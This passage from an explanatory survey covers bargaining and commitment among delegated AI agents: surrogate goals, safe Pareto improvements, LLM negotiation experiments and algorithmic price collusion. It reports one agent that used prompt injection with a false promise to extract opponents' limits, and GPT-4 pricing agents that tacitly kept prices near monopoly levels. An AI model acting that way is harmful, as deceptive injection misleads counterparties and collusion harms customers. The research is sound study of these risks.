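|---|---|---|---|
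| **Both demand 60** | 1/9 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |
| **Only agent 1 demands 60** | 2/9 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| **Only agent 2 demands 60** | 2/9 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| **Both demand 40** | 4/9 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

Each principal's average payoff at the mixed equilibrium rises by 10/9, from 40 to about 41.1. The principals do not have to agree on how likely a clash is. If both are confident of getting 60, no division of the 100 will satisfy them, but both can accept an arrangement that improves one outcome and leaves the others unchanged.

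Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the agents. First, they never choose strictly dominated actions, and removing those actions doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The demand game needs only the second assumption. The desert example needs both, because sending only a leader is a dominated action in the original game. Neither assumption determines which equilibrium the agents will choose. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning more widely, for example to comparing market rules that allow several equilibria.

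### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one principal can make such a change alone by giving its agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal added so that others will threaten it instead of something the principal values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

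Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his agent withdraws from a market. The advertisements would cost Bob $500. If his agent refuses 30% of the time and Alice always carries out her threat, the advertisements cost him $150 on average. Bob could make his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. She could then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat would cost her the same to carry out and be just as likely to work, but Bob would lose nothing if his agent refused.

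Bob could also tell his agent never to give in, but this would hurt Alice and might not stop her from carrying out threats. He could pay her to leave him alone, but would then have to estimate how much her threats were worth. A surrogate goal avoids both problems, provided Alice believes that the agent has it. But if the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. The substitute threat must also be about as hard for Alice to carry out as the original, since an easier one could encourage her to make more threats.

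### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that principals can't estimate how their agents will play. DiGiovanni and colleagues study principals who have beliefs about how their agents will play and maximise their expected payoffs. Each principal submits a readable program that contains a default strategy and a proposal for improving on bad outcomes. If the defaults would clash and both programs contain the same proposal, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they play their defaults.

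DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal never expects to lose by adding such a proposal, provided it is certain that other programs won't punish it for doing so. But the principals may propose different improvements. One might want each side to get 10 after a clash, while the other wants 50 for itself and 20 for its rival. The researchers therefore let each program list the outcomes it would accept, and this list can depend on the other program's list. A fixed rule then chooses an outcome that is on both lists.

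If we also assume that rivals won't punish certain additions to the list, each principal can secure at least its lowest payoff from any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the demand game, that payoff is 40, so a principal does no worse in a clash than it would have by giving way. The principals have a reason to offer this much because a rival gets no more from the clash than it could have had by demanding 40.

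### When a safety net encourages higher demands

Making a clash less costly can also make it more likely. If the agents in the original example accounted for the 10 they would actually get from a clash, the mixed equilibrium would change. Demanding 60 would yield 60(1 − p) + 10p on average, which equals 40 when p is 2/5. The agents would clash 16% of the time instead of 11%, and each principal would get 40 on average, so the whole gain would disappear.

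A fallback of 40 each makes it more tempting to demand 60. Demanding 60 then brings either 60 or 40, so it is never worse than demanding 40. If both principals respond by always demanding 60, they always clash and get 40 each, the same as in the mixed equilibrium without the arrangement. An agent with this habit could do damage when it meets a rival that doesn't take part. If that rival demands 60 a third of the time, they clash with probability 1/3 instead of 1/9, and both get 0 when they clash.

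The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks agents should offer a fallback only to rivals that don't raise their demands because of it. Under its condition of *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side accepts the fallback. A stricter condition requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not accept. For example, an agent might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most rivals to accept, but would demand only 50% if it knew its rival would not accept. This agent meets the first condition but not the stricter one, and the Center has not settled which is necessary.

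Checking either condition requires knowing what a rival would have done in a different situation. This is easier when agents are readable programs, but most agents are less transparent. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the principals choose their programs independently. A principal that commits early might influence its rival's choice, so the order of commitments could matter here too. The Center suggests that an agent may need to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

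### Arrangements that principals can check

Each principal also has a reason to cheat. Suppose the clash is worth 10 and the rival's agent demands 60 one third of the time. A principal who secretly tells its own agent always to demand 60 gets 60 × 2/3 + 10 × 1/3 = 43.3 on average, instead of 41.1. The principals therefore have to make their instructions depend on each other's and need proof that the agents are following those instructions.

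Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider this proof hard to provide because it requires a close look at how an agent makes decisions. They propose promises that others can check by watching what happens. In one example, Bob is negotiating a contract with Alice, a lawyer who would normally add loopholes, so he insists on a simple contract that limits the damage. If Alice publicly promises not to add loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract. Each of them then gets a payoff exactly 1 higher than before for every combination of demands they might make.

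In a *token game*, the players first promise how they will act for each combination of moves, then write down moves that mean nothing in themselves. The players keep their real aims, so nobody has to prove that an agent has an artificial one. For the players to treat the token game as equivalent to the original, each player's payoffs must be their original payoffs multiplied by a fixed number, plus a fixed amount.

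This rules out any such improvement in the demand game. The outcomes worth 60 and 40 already use the whole 100, so neither player can gain in them without the other losing. The new game must therefore leave payoffs of 60 and 40 unchanged, and any rescaling that does so also leaves 0 unchanged.

Outside money can get around this obstacle, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Suppose the players promise always to complete the full deal, and sell an outsider the right to whatever their demands leave over. The leftover amount is 100 after a clash and 20 if both demand 40, so at the mixed equilibrium it averages 100/9 + 20 × 4/9 = 20. If the outsider pays 20 in advance, each player gets an extra 10 whatever happens. Their incentives stay the same, but their average payoff rises from 40 to 50. The outsider has to estimate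 how often they will clash, and trust them not to coordinate their demands after the sale.

### Tests with language models

An agent with a surrogate goal has to respond to a harmless threat as it would to a real one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about his business or to burn the same amount of its own money.

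The simplest method was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. Another was fine-tuning (further training) on examples of the desired responses. A third used three separate prompts, in which the model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote any such threat as the corresponding real one, and responded to the rewritten version. The last prompt didn't mention surrogate goals, so the model could not refuse on the grounds that the threat was harmless. A variant of this method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

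Fine-tuning and the three-prompt method closely matched the models' usual responses to real threats, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where an agent could prevent money from burning but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' probability of acting by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The change was about 9 points with fine-tuning and more than 10 with the simple prompt if the model could not reason before answering. However, GPT-3.5, an older model, often refused to rewrite threats and gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

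These results come from models that are several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust the prompts to make the comparison meaningful. The models could only give in or refuse. A real agent might respond to an attack on its principal's reputation with advertisements of its own, but there is no obvious equivalent response to a threat to burn money. The tests also didn't include a threatener who could decide whether to believe the agent and which threat to make.

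The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in April 2026 that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes plans to test whether models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements later.

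## Bargaining between delegated agents

In the demand game, each agent makes a single demand, and incompatible demands can leave both with nothing. But most negotiators can make counteroffers. Two classic economic theories predict what they will agree on. One derives the agreement from properties that a reasonable agreement should have, and the other derives it from the offers that rational negotiators would make in turn. Both predictions depend on things a principal can choose when it writes an agent's mandate.

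### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash proposed the first theory in 1950. Two players can agree on any outcome in some set, and if they fail to agree they get their disagreement payoffs, d₁ and d₂. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs and neither gets less than its disagreement payoff. Nash proved that this is the only rule with four properties. No other outcome would be better for both players. Players in identical positions get the same. Changing the scale of a player's payoffs does not change the agreement, and neither does removing options that the players would not have chosen.

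Suppose two principals are dividing 100 and get nothing without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, x(100 − x), where x is the first principal's share, so each gets 50. If the first principal has another offer worth 20, the product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), which is highest at x = 60. Without such an offer, the first principal can still get 60 by mandating that its agent treat failure as worth 20, provided the other side knows about the mandate and cannot expect the principal to change it. But if the talks fail, the principal gets nothing.

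Risk aversion also lowers a principal's share. Suppose the first principal is risk-averse and values a share x at √x, while the second is risk-neutral. The product of their gains, √x · (100 − x), is highest at x = 33.3, so the first principal gets almost 17 less than an even split. It could get 50 by sending a risk-neutral agent.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein modeled how players reach agreement, which Nash's theory doesn't describe. Player 1 proposes a division of a total worth 1. Player 2 can accept, which ends the game, or refuse and make its own proposal one round later. The players keep alternating until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Players value later payoffs less. For each round of delay, a player multiplies the payoff by its discount factor, δ₁ or δ₂, so a higher factor means more patience.

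The game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium. Player 2 accepts the first offer, and player 1 gets

(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

To derive the formula, let x be the share player 1 gets when it proposes, and y the share player 2 gets when it proposes. Each proposer offers the other just enough to stop it from waiting, so 1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving these equations gives the formula for x.

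That leaves open whether there are other equilibria. The usual argument that there are none puts limits on what player 1 could get.

1. Let M be the most that player 1 gets in any equilibrium when it proposes first, and m the least.
2. When player 2 proposes, player 1 accepts anything above δ₁M, because it cannot do better by waiting. Player 2 can therefore be sure of at least 1 − δ₁M.
3. When player 1 proposes, player 2 refuses anything below δ₂(1 − δ₁M). So M is at most 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁M), which means that M is at most (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).
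4. The same reasoning with the limits reversed shows that m is at least this number. Since m can't exceed M, both are equal to it.

In Rubinstein's model, if both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53 of the total. This small advantage from moving first disappears as the rounds become shorter, and two equally patient players then split the total equally, as in Nash's theory. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes Rubinstein's result as essentially the same solution as Nash's, derived differently.

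### Sending a more patient agent

Now suppose both principals have a true discount factor of 0.9, but each can give its agent a factor of 0.99. If the other side believes the mandate, the agents divide the total as follows, with the first proposer's share listed first.

| | Responder's agent has 0.9 | Responder's agent has 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer's agent has 0.9** | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.09, 0.91 |
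| **Proposer's agent has 0.99** | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Each principal does better with the more patient agent, whichever agent the other picks, so both choose the 0.99 agent and end up with nearly the same shares as before. Unlike firms that compete on quantity, they lose nothing as a pair, because the agents still agree at once and divide the same total.

The principals have no reason to stop at a discount factor of 0.99, because a proposing agent with a factor of 0.999 gets a share of 0.91 against an agent with 0.99. If both agents reach a factor of 1, neither loses anything by waiting and Rubinstein's result fails. Every division is then an equilibrium, so the theory no longer predicts which one the agents will choose.

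A principal loses nothing from its own agent's false patience here, because that patience only affects what the agents would do if they failed to agree. The agents agree in the first round, so neither principal has to wait.

### False patience when information is private

In Rubinstein's model, the players have complete information about each other. If one side has private information, the other may use delay to learn it, and the principal then bears the loss from waiting.

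Imagine a seller with no costs and a buyer who values an item at 100 with probability 0.3 and at 40 otherwise. The seller names a price and, if the buyer refuses, names a second price one round later. Both have a discount factor of 0.9. The second price will be 40, since asking 100 would bring at most 30 on average. A buyer with the high value can gain 60 by waiting, which is worth 54 now, so it will pay at most 46 in the first round. A seller that asks 46 first expects

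0.3 × 46 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 40 = 39.

It does better by asking 40 immediately, which either buyer accepts.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would ask 46 first, because it would expect 41.5 from doing so. But its principal loses a tenth of a payment's value when it arrives a round late, so the principal gets 39 instead of 40. The agent's greater patience brings the principal no offsetting gain, because the highest price the buyer will accept depends on the buyer's own patience.

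Longer delays hurt the principal more. The same agent would rather wait eight rounds for a payment of 60 than take 55 now, even though 60 after eight rounds is worth only about 26 to its principal.

### Nine models against the theory

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how language models bargain when one side has private information. In their game, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 or 40 units, while the seller thinks the two are equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. The prompts included the payoff formulas and both sides' discount factors, but no advice on strategy.

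The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player acts optimally at every stage and updates its beliefs correctly from the offers it sees. The table covers the 2,160 negotiations in the main experiment, where each model played against itself. Surplus is the total profit the two sides could make.

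| | Agreements | Average rounds | Surplus before discounting | Surplus after discounting | Losing contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagship models** | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| **Mid-tier models** | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| **Baseline models** | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| **All models** | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| **Equilibrium** | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

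The agents nearly always reached a deal, usually a good one, but took more than twice as long as the theory predicts. Delay alone wasted 21% to 34% of the possible surplus, depending on the discount factors. The flagship models found better terms than the baseline models but negotiated for longer, which cancelled out their advantage. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, an extreme case, reached 98.7% of the surplus before discounting but only 50.8% after it.

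The sellers' first offers caused some of the delay. In equilibrium, the seller starts with an offer designed for a buyer with high demand, who accepts it, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer. The models instead opened with about 60 units, the average of high and low demand, which suited neither type of buyer. When buyers made the first offer, they asked for about 78 units if demand was high and 42 if it was low, as the theory predicts.

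A contract counts as losing if it gives either side a negative expected profit. The prompts told the agents to refuse such contracts. Most of the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that do not reason through a problem before answering. Their negotiations ended in a losing contract 36% and 20% of the time, respectively, compared with 2.9% for the third baseline model. When flagship models from different companies negotiated with each other, three of the 480 deals with Qwen3-Max as the seller were losing ones. Liang and Xu recommend that firms using weaker models add a program that checks both sides' profits before a contract takes effect.

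The agents' discount factors affected how they shared the surplus, but less than in theory. With factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the buyer should have received about 13% of the surplus but received 40%. With the factors reversed, the buyer should have received about 91% but received 71%. A principal that overstates its patience to agents like these will therefore probably gain less than Rubinstein's formula suggests.

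Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but the factors they included explained only about 15% of the total variation, so patience accounted for roughly 14% of the total. They did not include which company had made the model as a factor.

### Choosing an agent's patience

Liang and Xu distinguish two kinds of patience that are the same in ordinary bargaining theory. Economic patience reflects how much delay hurts the principal, and strategic patience is the discount factor in the agent's prompt. Two language models can exchange offers in seconds, while the delays that matter to a firm come from steps such as human review and approval. The discount factor in the prompt therefore doesn't have to match the principal's economic patience. For the same reason, Liang and Xu treat the losses from delay in their main experiment as a stress test, not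 an estimate of firms' actual losses.

To find the best setting, the researchers gave one agent a factor of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 and kept the other agent's at 0.9. Both agents knew both factors. They then calculated what each result was worth to a principal whose economic patience was either 0.9 or 0.7.

| Economic patience | Role | Best prompted patience on average |
|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | Seller | 0.9 for all nine models |
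| **0.9** | Buyer | 0.9 for four models, lower for five |
| **0.7** | Seller | 0.9 for seven models, 0.7 for two |
| **0.7** | Buyer | 0.7 for four models, 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two |

When delay was moderately costly, most sellers benefited from exaggerating their patience. For buyers, the best patience setting varied by model. GPT-5.2 did best with a setting of 0.9, whether its economic patience was 0.7 or 0.9. Google's two Gemini 3 models also did best with 0.9 when their economic patience was 0.9, but with 0.4 when it was 0.7.

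Some buyers gained a lot by seeming less patient than they were. When a buyer's actual patience factor was 0.9, setting its agent's to 0.7 earned it an extra 278 with GPT-4o-mini and 234 with GPT-5-mini. An ideal contract in this game creates an average surplus of about 1,560. Some of the gain may come from settling sooner. In the main experiment, lowering the buyer's factor from 0.9 to 0.4 cut the average negotiation from 3.4 rounds to 2.6.

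The experiment does not test the scenario in the earlier table, where a principal with a true factor of 0.9 sends an agent with 0.99. The highest setting was 0.9, so such a principal could only match or understate its economic patience. The sellers all preferred 0.9, but they might have preferred a higher setting if one had been available. Liang and Xu also held the other side's patience fixed, so they did not study what happens when both principals choose a setting. With only 15 negotiations for each combination of settings, some differences between models may be due to chance.

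### Does a better model get better terms?

Anthropic's Project Deal, which compared Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, suggests that a stronger model gets better deals for its user. Anthropic reports that an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. Even so, of the 28 participants who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

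Liang and Xu found the same pattern within OpenAI's models. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2% when the seller was GPT-5.2, and from 52.3% to 41.9% when the seller was GPT-5-mini.

The pattern did not hold when flagship models from different companies met. As sellers, Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% of the surplus and GPT-5.2 kept 43%, but Qwen3-Max kept only 27%. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max took 91% of the surplus when it played against itself but only about 60% against the other two companies' sellers, so much of its apparent strength as a buyer came from its own weakness as a seller. A firm therefore can't judge how well an agent bargains by watching it negotiate with a copy of itself.

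This also helps explain why *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) concluded that better models do not bargain better. The study used four small OpenAI models, each playing both buyer and seller of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The Nash solution is $230,000, which was also the median price when people negotiated. The models' medians ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. But when the same model plays both sides, a more skilful model improves both, and the price need not change. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a better model would beat a worse one.

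Shah and colleagues also varied each side's time pressure and its alternatives to a deal. Both should affect the price in Nash's and Rubinstein's theories, but the models did not respond consistently. When GPT-4o-mini had full information about the house and the market, its median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios. Liang and Xu's agents did respond to patience, perhaps because most were more capable models or because their prompts stated patience as a number in a payoff formula. A principal with a strong position may need to tell its agent exactly what that position is worth.

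In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations in which five leading models each played buyer and seller against every model. The most successful model opened with an extreme price, made measured concessions and did not rush to agree. It got the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of agreement. A model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer, because it missed the chance to learn the seller's limit from a series of offers.

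These results measure different skills, so they conflict less than they appear to. In Liang and Xu's experiments, more capable models were better at finding efficient terms and avoiding losses. A model's share of the surplus also depends on its opponent's style, so a general ranking of models is not enough to predict which one will get more.

### Instructions and tone

Principals can also affect the result through their instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents and every agent negotiated with every other. According to Liang and Xu, the final version of the study covers 182,812 negotiations between agents designed by 286 people. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the prompts and from chance.

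Agents with warm, friendly prompts reached agreement more often. In negotiations over several issues, such as a tenancy or a job offer, this gave them more value overall, even though they got less than colder agents from the deals they reached. As a hypothetical example, a warm agent that gets 45 points out of 100 in 90% of its negotiations, and nothing in the rest, would average 40.5. A ruthless agent that gets 60 points in 60% of its negotiations would average 36.

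An agent can be warm without making generous offers. One effective agent, described in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), was told to act like a therapist and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible. Bergemann and colleagues' best model similarly opened with an aggressive price, then conceded enough to close the deal. Aggression works less well without those concessions. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), statistical agents designed for a trading game earned more than people or language models, although other players often rejected their aggressive offers. The language models traded more conservatively and earned about as much as people.

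Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warm and cold prompts at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. GPT-4o-mini was the model that most often agreed to losing contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment, so tactics that work against it may not work against a stronger model. One of the agents that claimed the most value relied on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message to manipulate the model that reads it. The agent asked its opponents to list their offers from first to final and assured them that it would not see the answers.

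In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), participants wrote prompts for AI agents that bought and sold a used car. The participants' gender and personality helped predict how well their agents did, although the agents had no access to this information. Participants also differed in what the researchers call machine fluency, the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own aims. Imas reports that the outcomes were, if anything, more varied than when people negotiated for themselves.

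Project Deal seems to contradict this, since aggressive instructions made no clear difference there. But the participants did not write their own prompts, which probably reduced differences in fluency. The asking prices they chose did affect what sellers received. Sellers who wanted aggressive tactics asked for about $26 more on average and received about $6 more per item sold.

### Gains for people who do not delegate

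Rubinstein's players divide a fixed total. In many negotiations, a good offer can also increase the total, so one person's agent may help the other side. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people in groups of three. The players traded chips of different colours, and each player knew only their own values for the chips. In separate games, they could use an adviser that recommended a move, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, or a delegate that acted without their approval. All three used the same model, and players could decide at every turn whether to use the assistance available in that game.

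Groups of people without AI achieved about 54% of the highest possible gain in this game. Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62%, compared with 54% for the adviser and 56% for the coach. In the games with a delegate, players who never used it to make an offer each gained 21.8% of the group's highest possible gain, compared with 17.9% for each person in the groups without AI.

The suggested reason is that delegates proposed larger and less even trades, which were worth more to the people who received them. People tended to propose small swaps of one chip for another. They also sent only 71% of the adviser's recommended offers unchanged, and their edits may have removed some of the best trades.

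This is only suggestive evidence of a benefit to others. The figures for groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, and the gain to non-users was not statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. They also did not assign people to use the delegate or go without it, so users and non-users may have differed in skill. Participants did not seem to recognise the delegate's advantage. When asked which kind of help they would choose next time, 107 picked the adviser and only 47 picked the delegate.

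### Why some good trades never happen

Even perfectly rational negotiators will miss some worthwhile deals if their values are private. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller of one item. Each knows only what the item is worth to them, and the two values are independent draws from continuous ranges that overlap. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem states that no rules for trading can meet all four of these conditions:

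- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller.
- Honest reporting of values is an equilibrium.
- Each side is willing to take part after learning its own value.
- No outsider has to add money.

When both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average gain would be 1/6 if every worthwhile trade took place. Charging the buyer the seller's value makes the buyer report honestly, because its report affects whether it buys but not what it pays. The buyer then keeps the whole gain from trade. Paying the seller the buyer's value makes the seller honest in the same way, but the seller then also keeps the whole gain. Together they would receive 1/3 on average, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules can avoid a shortfall.

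Even agents that bargain well can miss deals that would benefit both principals. Suppose each principal gives its agent a price limit, and the agents honestly compare limits and split the difference, which is the Nash bargaining solution for those limits. The principals still have a reason to misstate their limits. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) found an equilibrium in which a buyer with value b sets a limit of 2b/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value s sets a limit of 2s/3 + 1/4. If the buyer's value is 0.6 and the seller's is 0.5, their limits are about 0.48 and 0.58, so the agents find no deal.

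In this equilibrium, the agents trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The principals get 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain, and no rules can do better in this case without a subsidy. The theorem applies to delegation because choosing a mandate is a way of reporting a value. It therefore holds however clever or honest the agents are, as long as their principals can choose what to tell them.

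### What delegation could change

Delegation could still help if it made the theorem's assumption of private values false. An agent might learn its principal's value directly, for instance from a firm's accounts, and be able to prove it to the other side. Attestation alone wouldn't be enough, because it can prove what limit an agent has but not whether the principal set that limit honestly.

Forcing an agent to reveal its limit is a poor substitute. An agent that knows the other side's limit can take nearly all the gain. The agent that used prompt injection got its opponents to reveal their limits, and Shah and colleagues found that some models revealed theirs early even though their instructions forbade it. Principals who expect such leaks have a reason to give their agents stricter limits, which would prevent more deals.

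A more promising change is to commit earlier. A firm might authorise an agent to handle a year's purchases before it knows how much each one will be worth. In the example with values from 0 to 1, a trading platform could charge each side 1/12 per potential trade in advance to cover the average shortfall of 1/6. Each side would expect to gain 1/6 from trading, or 1/12 after the charge, and every worthwhile trade could take place.

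This works only if the principals can't withdraw after learning their values. A buyer that already knew its value was 0.3 would expect to gain only 0.045 from trading, so it would refuse to pay 1/12. A platform could also pay the shortfall from its other income, which would relax the condition that no outsider adds money.

### Training models to trade

Bergemann and colleagues built a trading environment with the same kind of private information. A buyer and a seller each have a secret price limit, and sometimes no price would benefit both. The agents make formal offers separately from their written messages, so software can distinguish binding prices from remarks about prices. An agreement is not always a success here, unlike in Liang and Xu's game, where a profitable contract always existed. General-purpose models sometimes accepted losing deals or failed to walk away when no good deal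 was possible.

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. First they fine-tuned the models on AI-generated examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them reach fewer deals. Then they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for good results in practice against a fixed opponent. The models reached more deals again but lost some of the extra surplus.

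Some tension of this kind is unavoidable under the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. An agent that holds out for a better price will lose some worthwhile trades, and one that accepts easily will keep less of the gain. But Bergemann and colleagues trace the problem in their training to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly refusing a bad deal and accepting a losing one. They suggest adding a penalty for losing deals and training against a wider range of opponents. Current models can probably improve both their share of the surplus and their rate of agreement, since the best model in the tournament had the highest of both.

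## Collusion among pricing and trading agents

When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent strike a deal, both principals usually gain. Two agents that sell to the same customers could also gain from a deal with each other, but their customers would lose. Collusion is coordination that benefits the coordinating players at the expense of those the rules are meant to protect. Sellers can collude without a contract or even a conversation. If they compete often enough, fear of a price war alone can keep their prices high.

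### Why repetition allows high prices

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma infinitely many times. Each plays a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. If δ is their discount factor, cooperating is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 3 now and 0 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3.

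The repeated-game folk theorem generalises this. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others can hold them to. With more than two players, the theorem needs a mild extra condition. Tennenholtz's theorem for programs has the same form, but his players read each other's code instead of playing repeatedly.

In Bertrand's model, the simplest model of price competition, n identical firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. In a single round the price falls to cost, because a rival could undercut any higher price. Suppose instead that the firms compete repeatedly and all charge a higher price, earning a total profit of π per period, or π/n each. A firm that undercuts by a penny earns almost π per period for L periods, until the others notice and charge cost forever.

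- Colluding is worth (π/n)/(1 − δ).
- Undercutting is worth π(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)), which equals π(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ).

Collusion can therefore last when

δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, up to 20 firms can collude if they take a year to notice a price cut. If they notice within a day, about 7,000 can. Two firms can collude even if they take 13 years to notice a price cut. Software that checks rivals' prices every day makes collusion much easier to sustain in this model.

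But the condition does not depend on π, so it allows every price between cost and the monopoly price. Charging cost in every period is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect 7,000 sellers to settle on the same high price without talking. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point, that the theory shows which equilibria exist but does not predict which one sellers will reach.

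The price sellers reach depends on how their agents choose. Prices can stay high because agents learn to punish price cuts, because they stop learning too early, because a seller commits to an algorithm that changes how its rival behaves, or because the sellers share a supplier or model.

### Agents that learn to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence of learned punishment. In its simulated market, pricing algorithms competed using Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each price will earn in the long run. The algorithms could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and prices then slowly rose again.

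In their market, each unit costs the seller 1, and a seller that charges more than its rival loses only some of its customers. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.93. For every 100 potential customers, each seller earns 33.7 if both charge the monopoly price and 22.3 if both charge the competitive price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93 earns 41.2. A grim trigger can therefore sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor is at least about 0.4.

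Q-learning needs long, expensive training, and competitors can easily exploit the trained algorithm. Language models need no such training, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices for both sellers in the same market. The agents saw prices and their own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and could leave themselves notes. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit, but told them nothing about the demand formula or whether the rival was an AI.

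The experiment consisted of 21 simulations of 300 periods with each of two prompts. The first prompt stressed that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended well above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the second prompt and were higher with the first, which brought profits close to the monopoly level.

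In some of their notes, the agents wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to earlier periods and replaced the agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

The agents might not have punished a price cut severely enough to deter one. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the profitability prompt cut its own next price by only about 0.01 on average. If agents responded to large cuts in the same proportion, a seller could permanently lower its price from 1.93 to 1.66 and earn about 39 per period instead of 33.7. The agents may respond more strongly to large cuts, which the average would hide, but if they don't, they were avoiding a price war that their rival would not have started.

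### What later experiments changed

The effect persists in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

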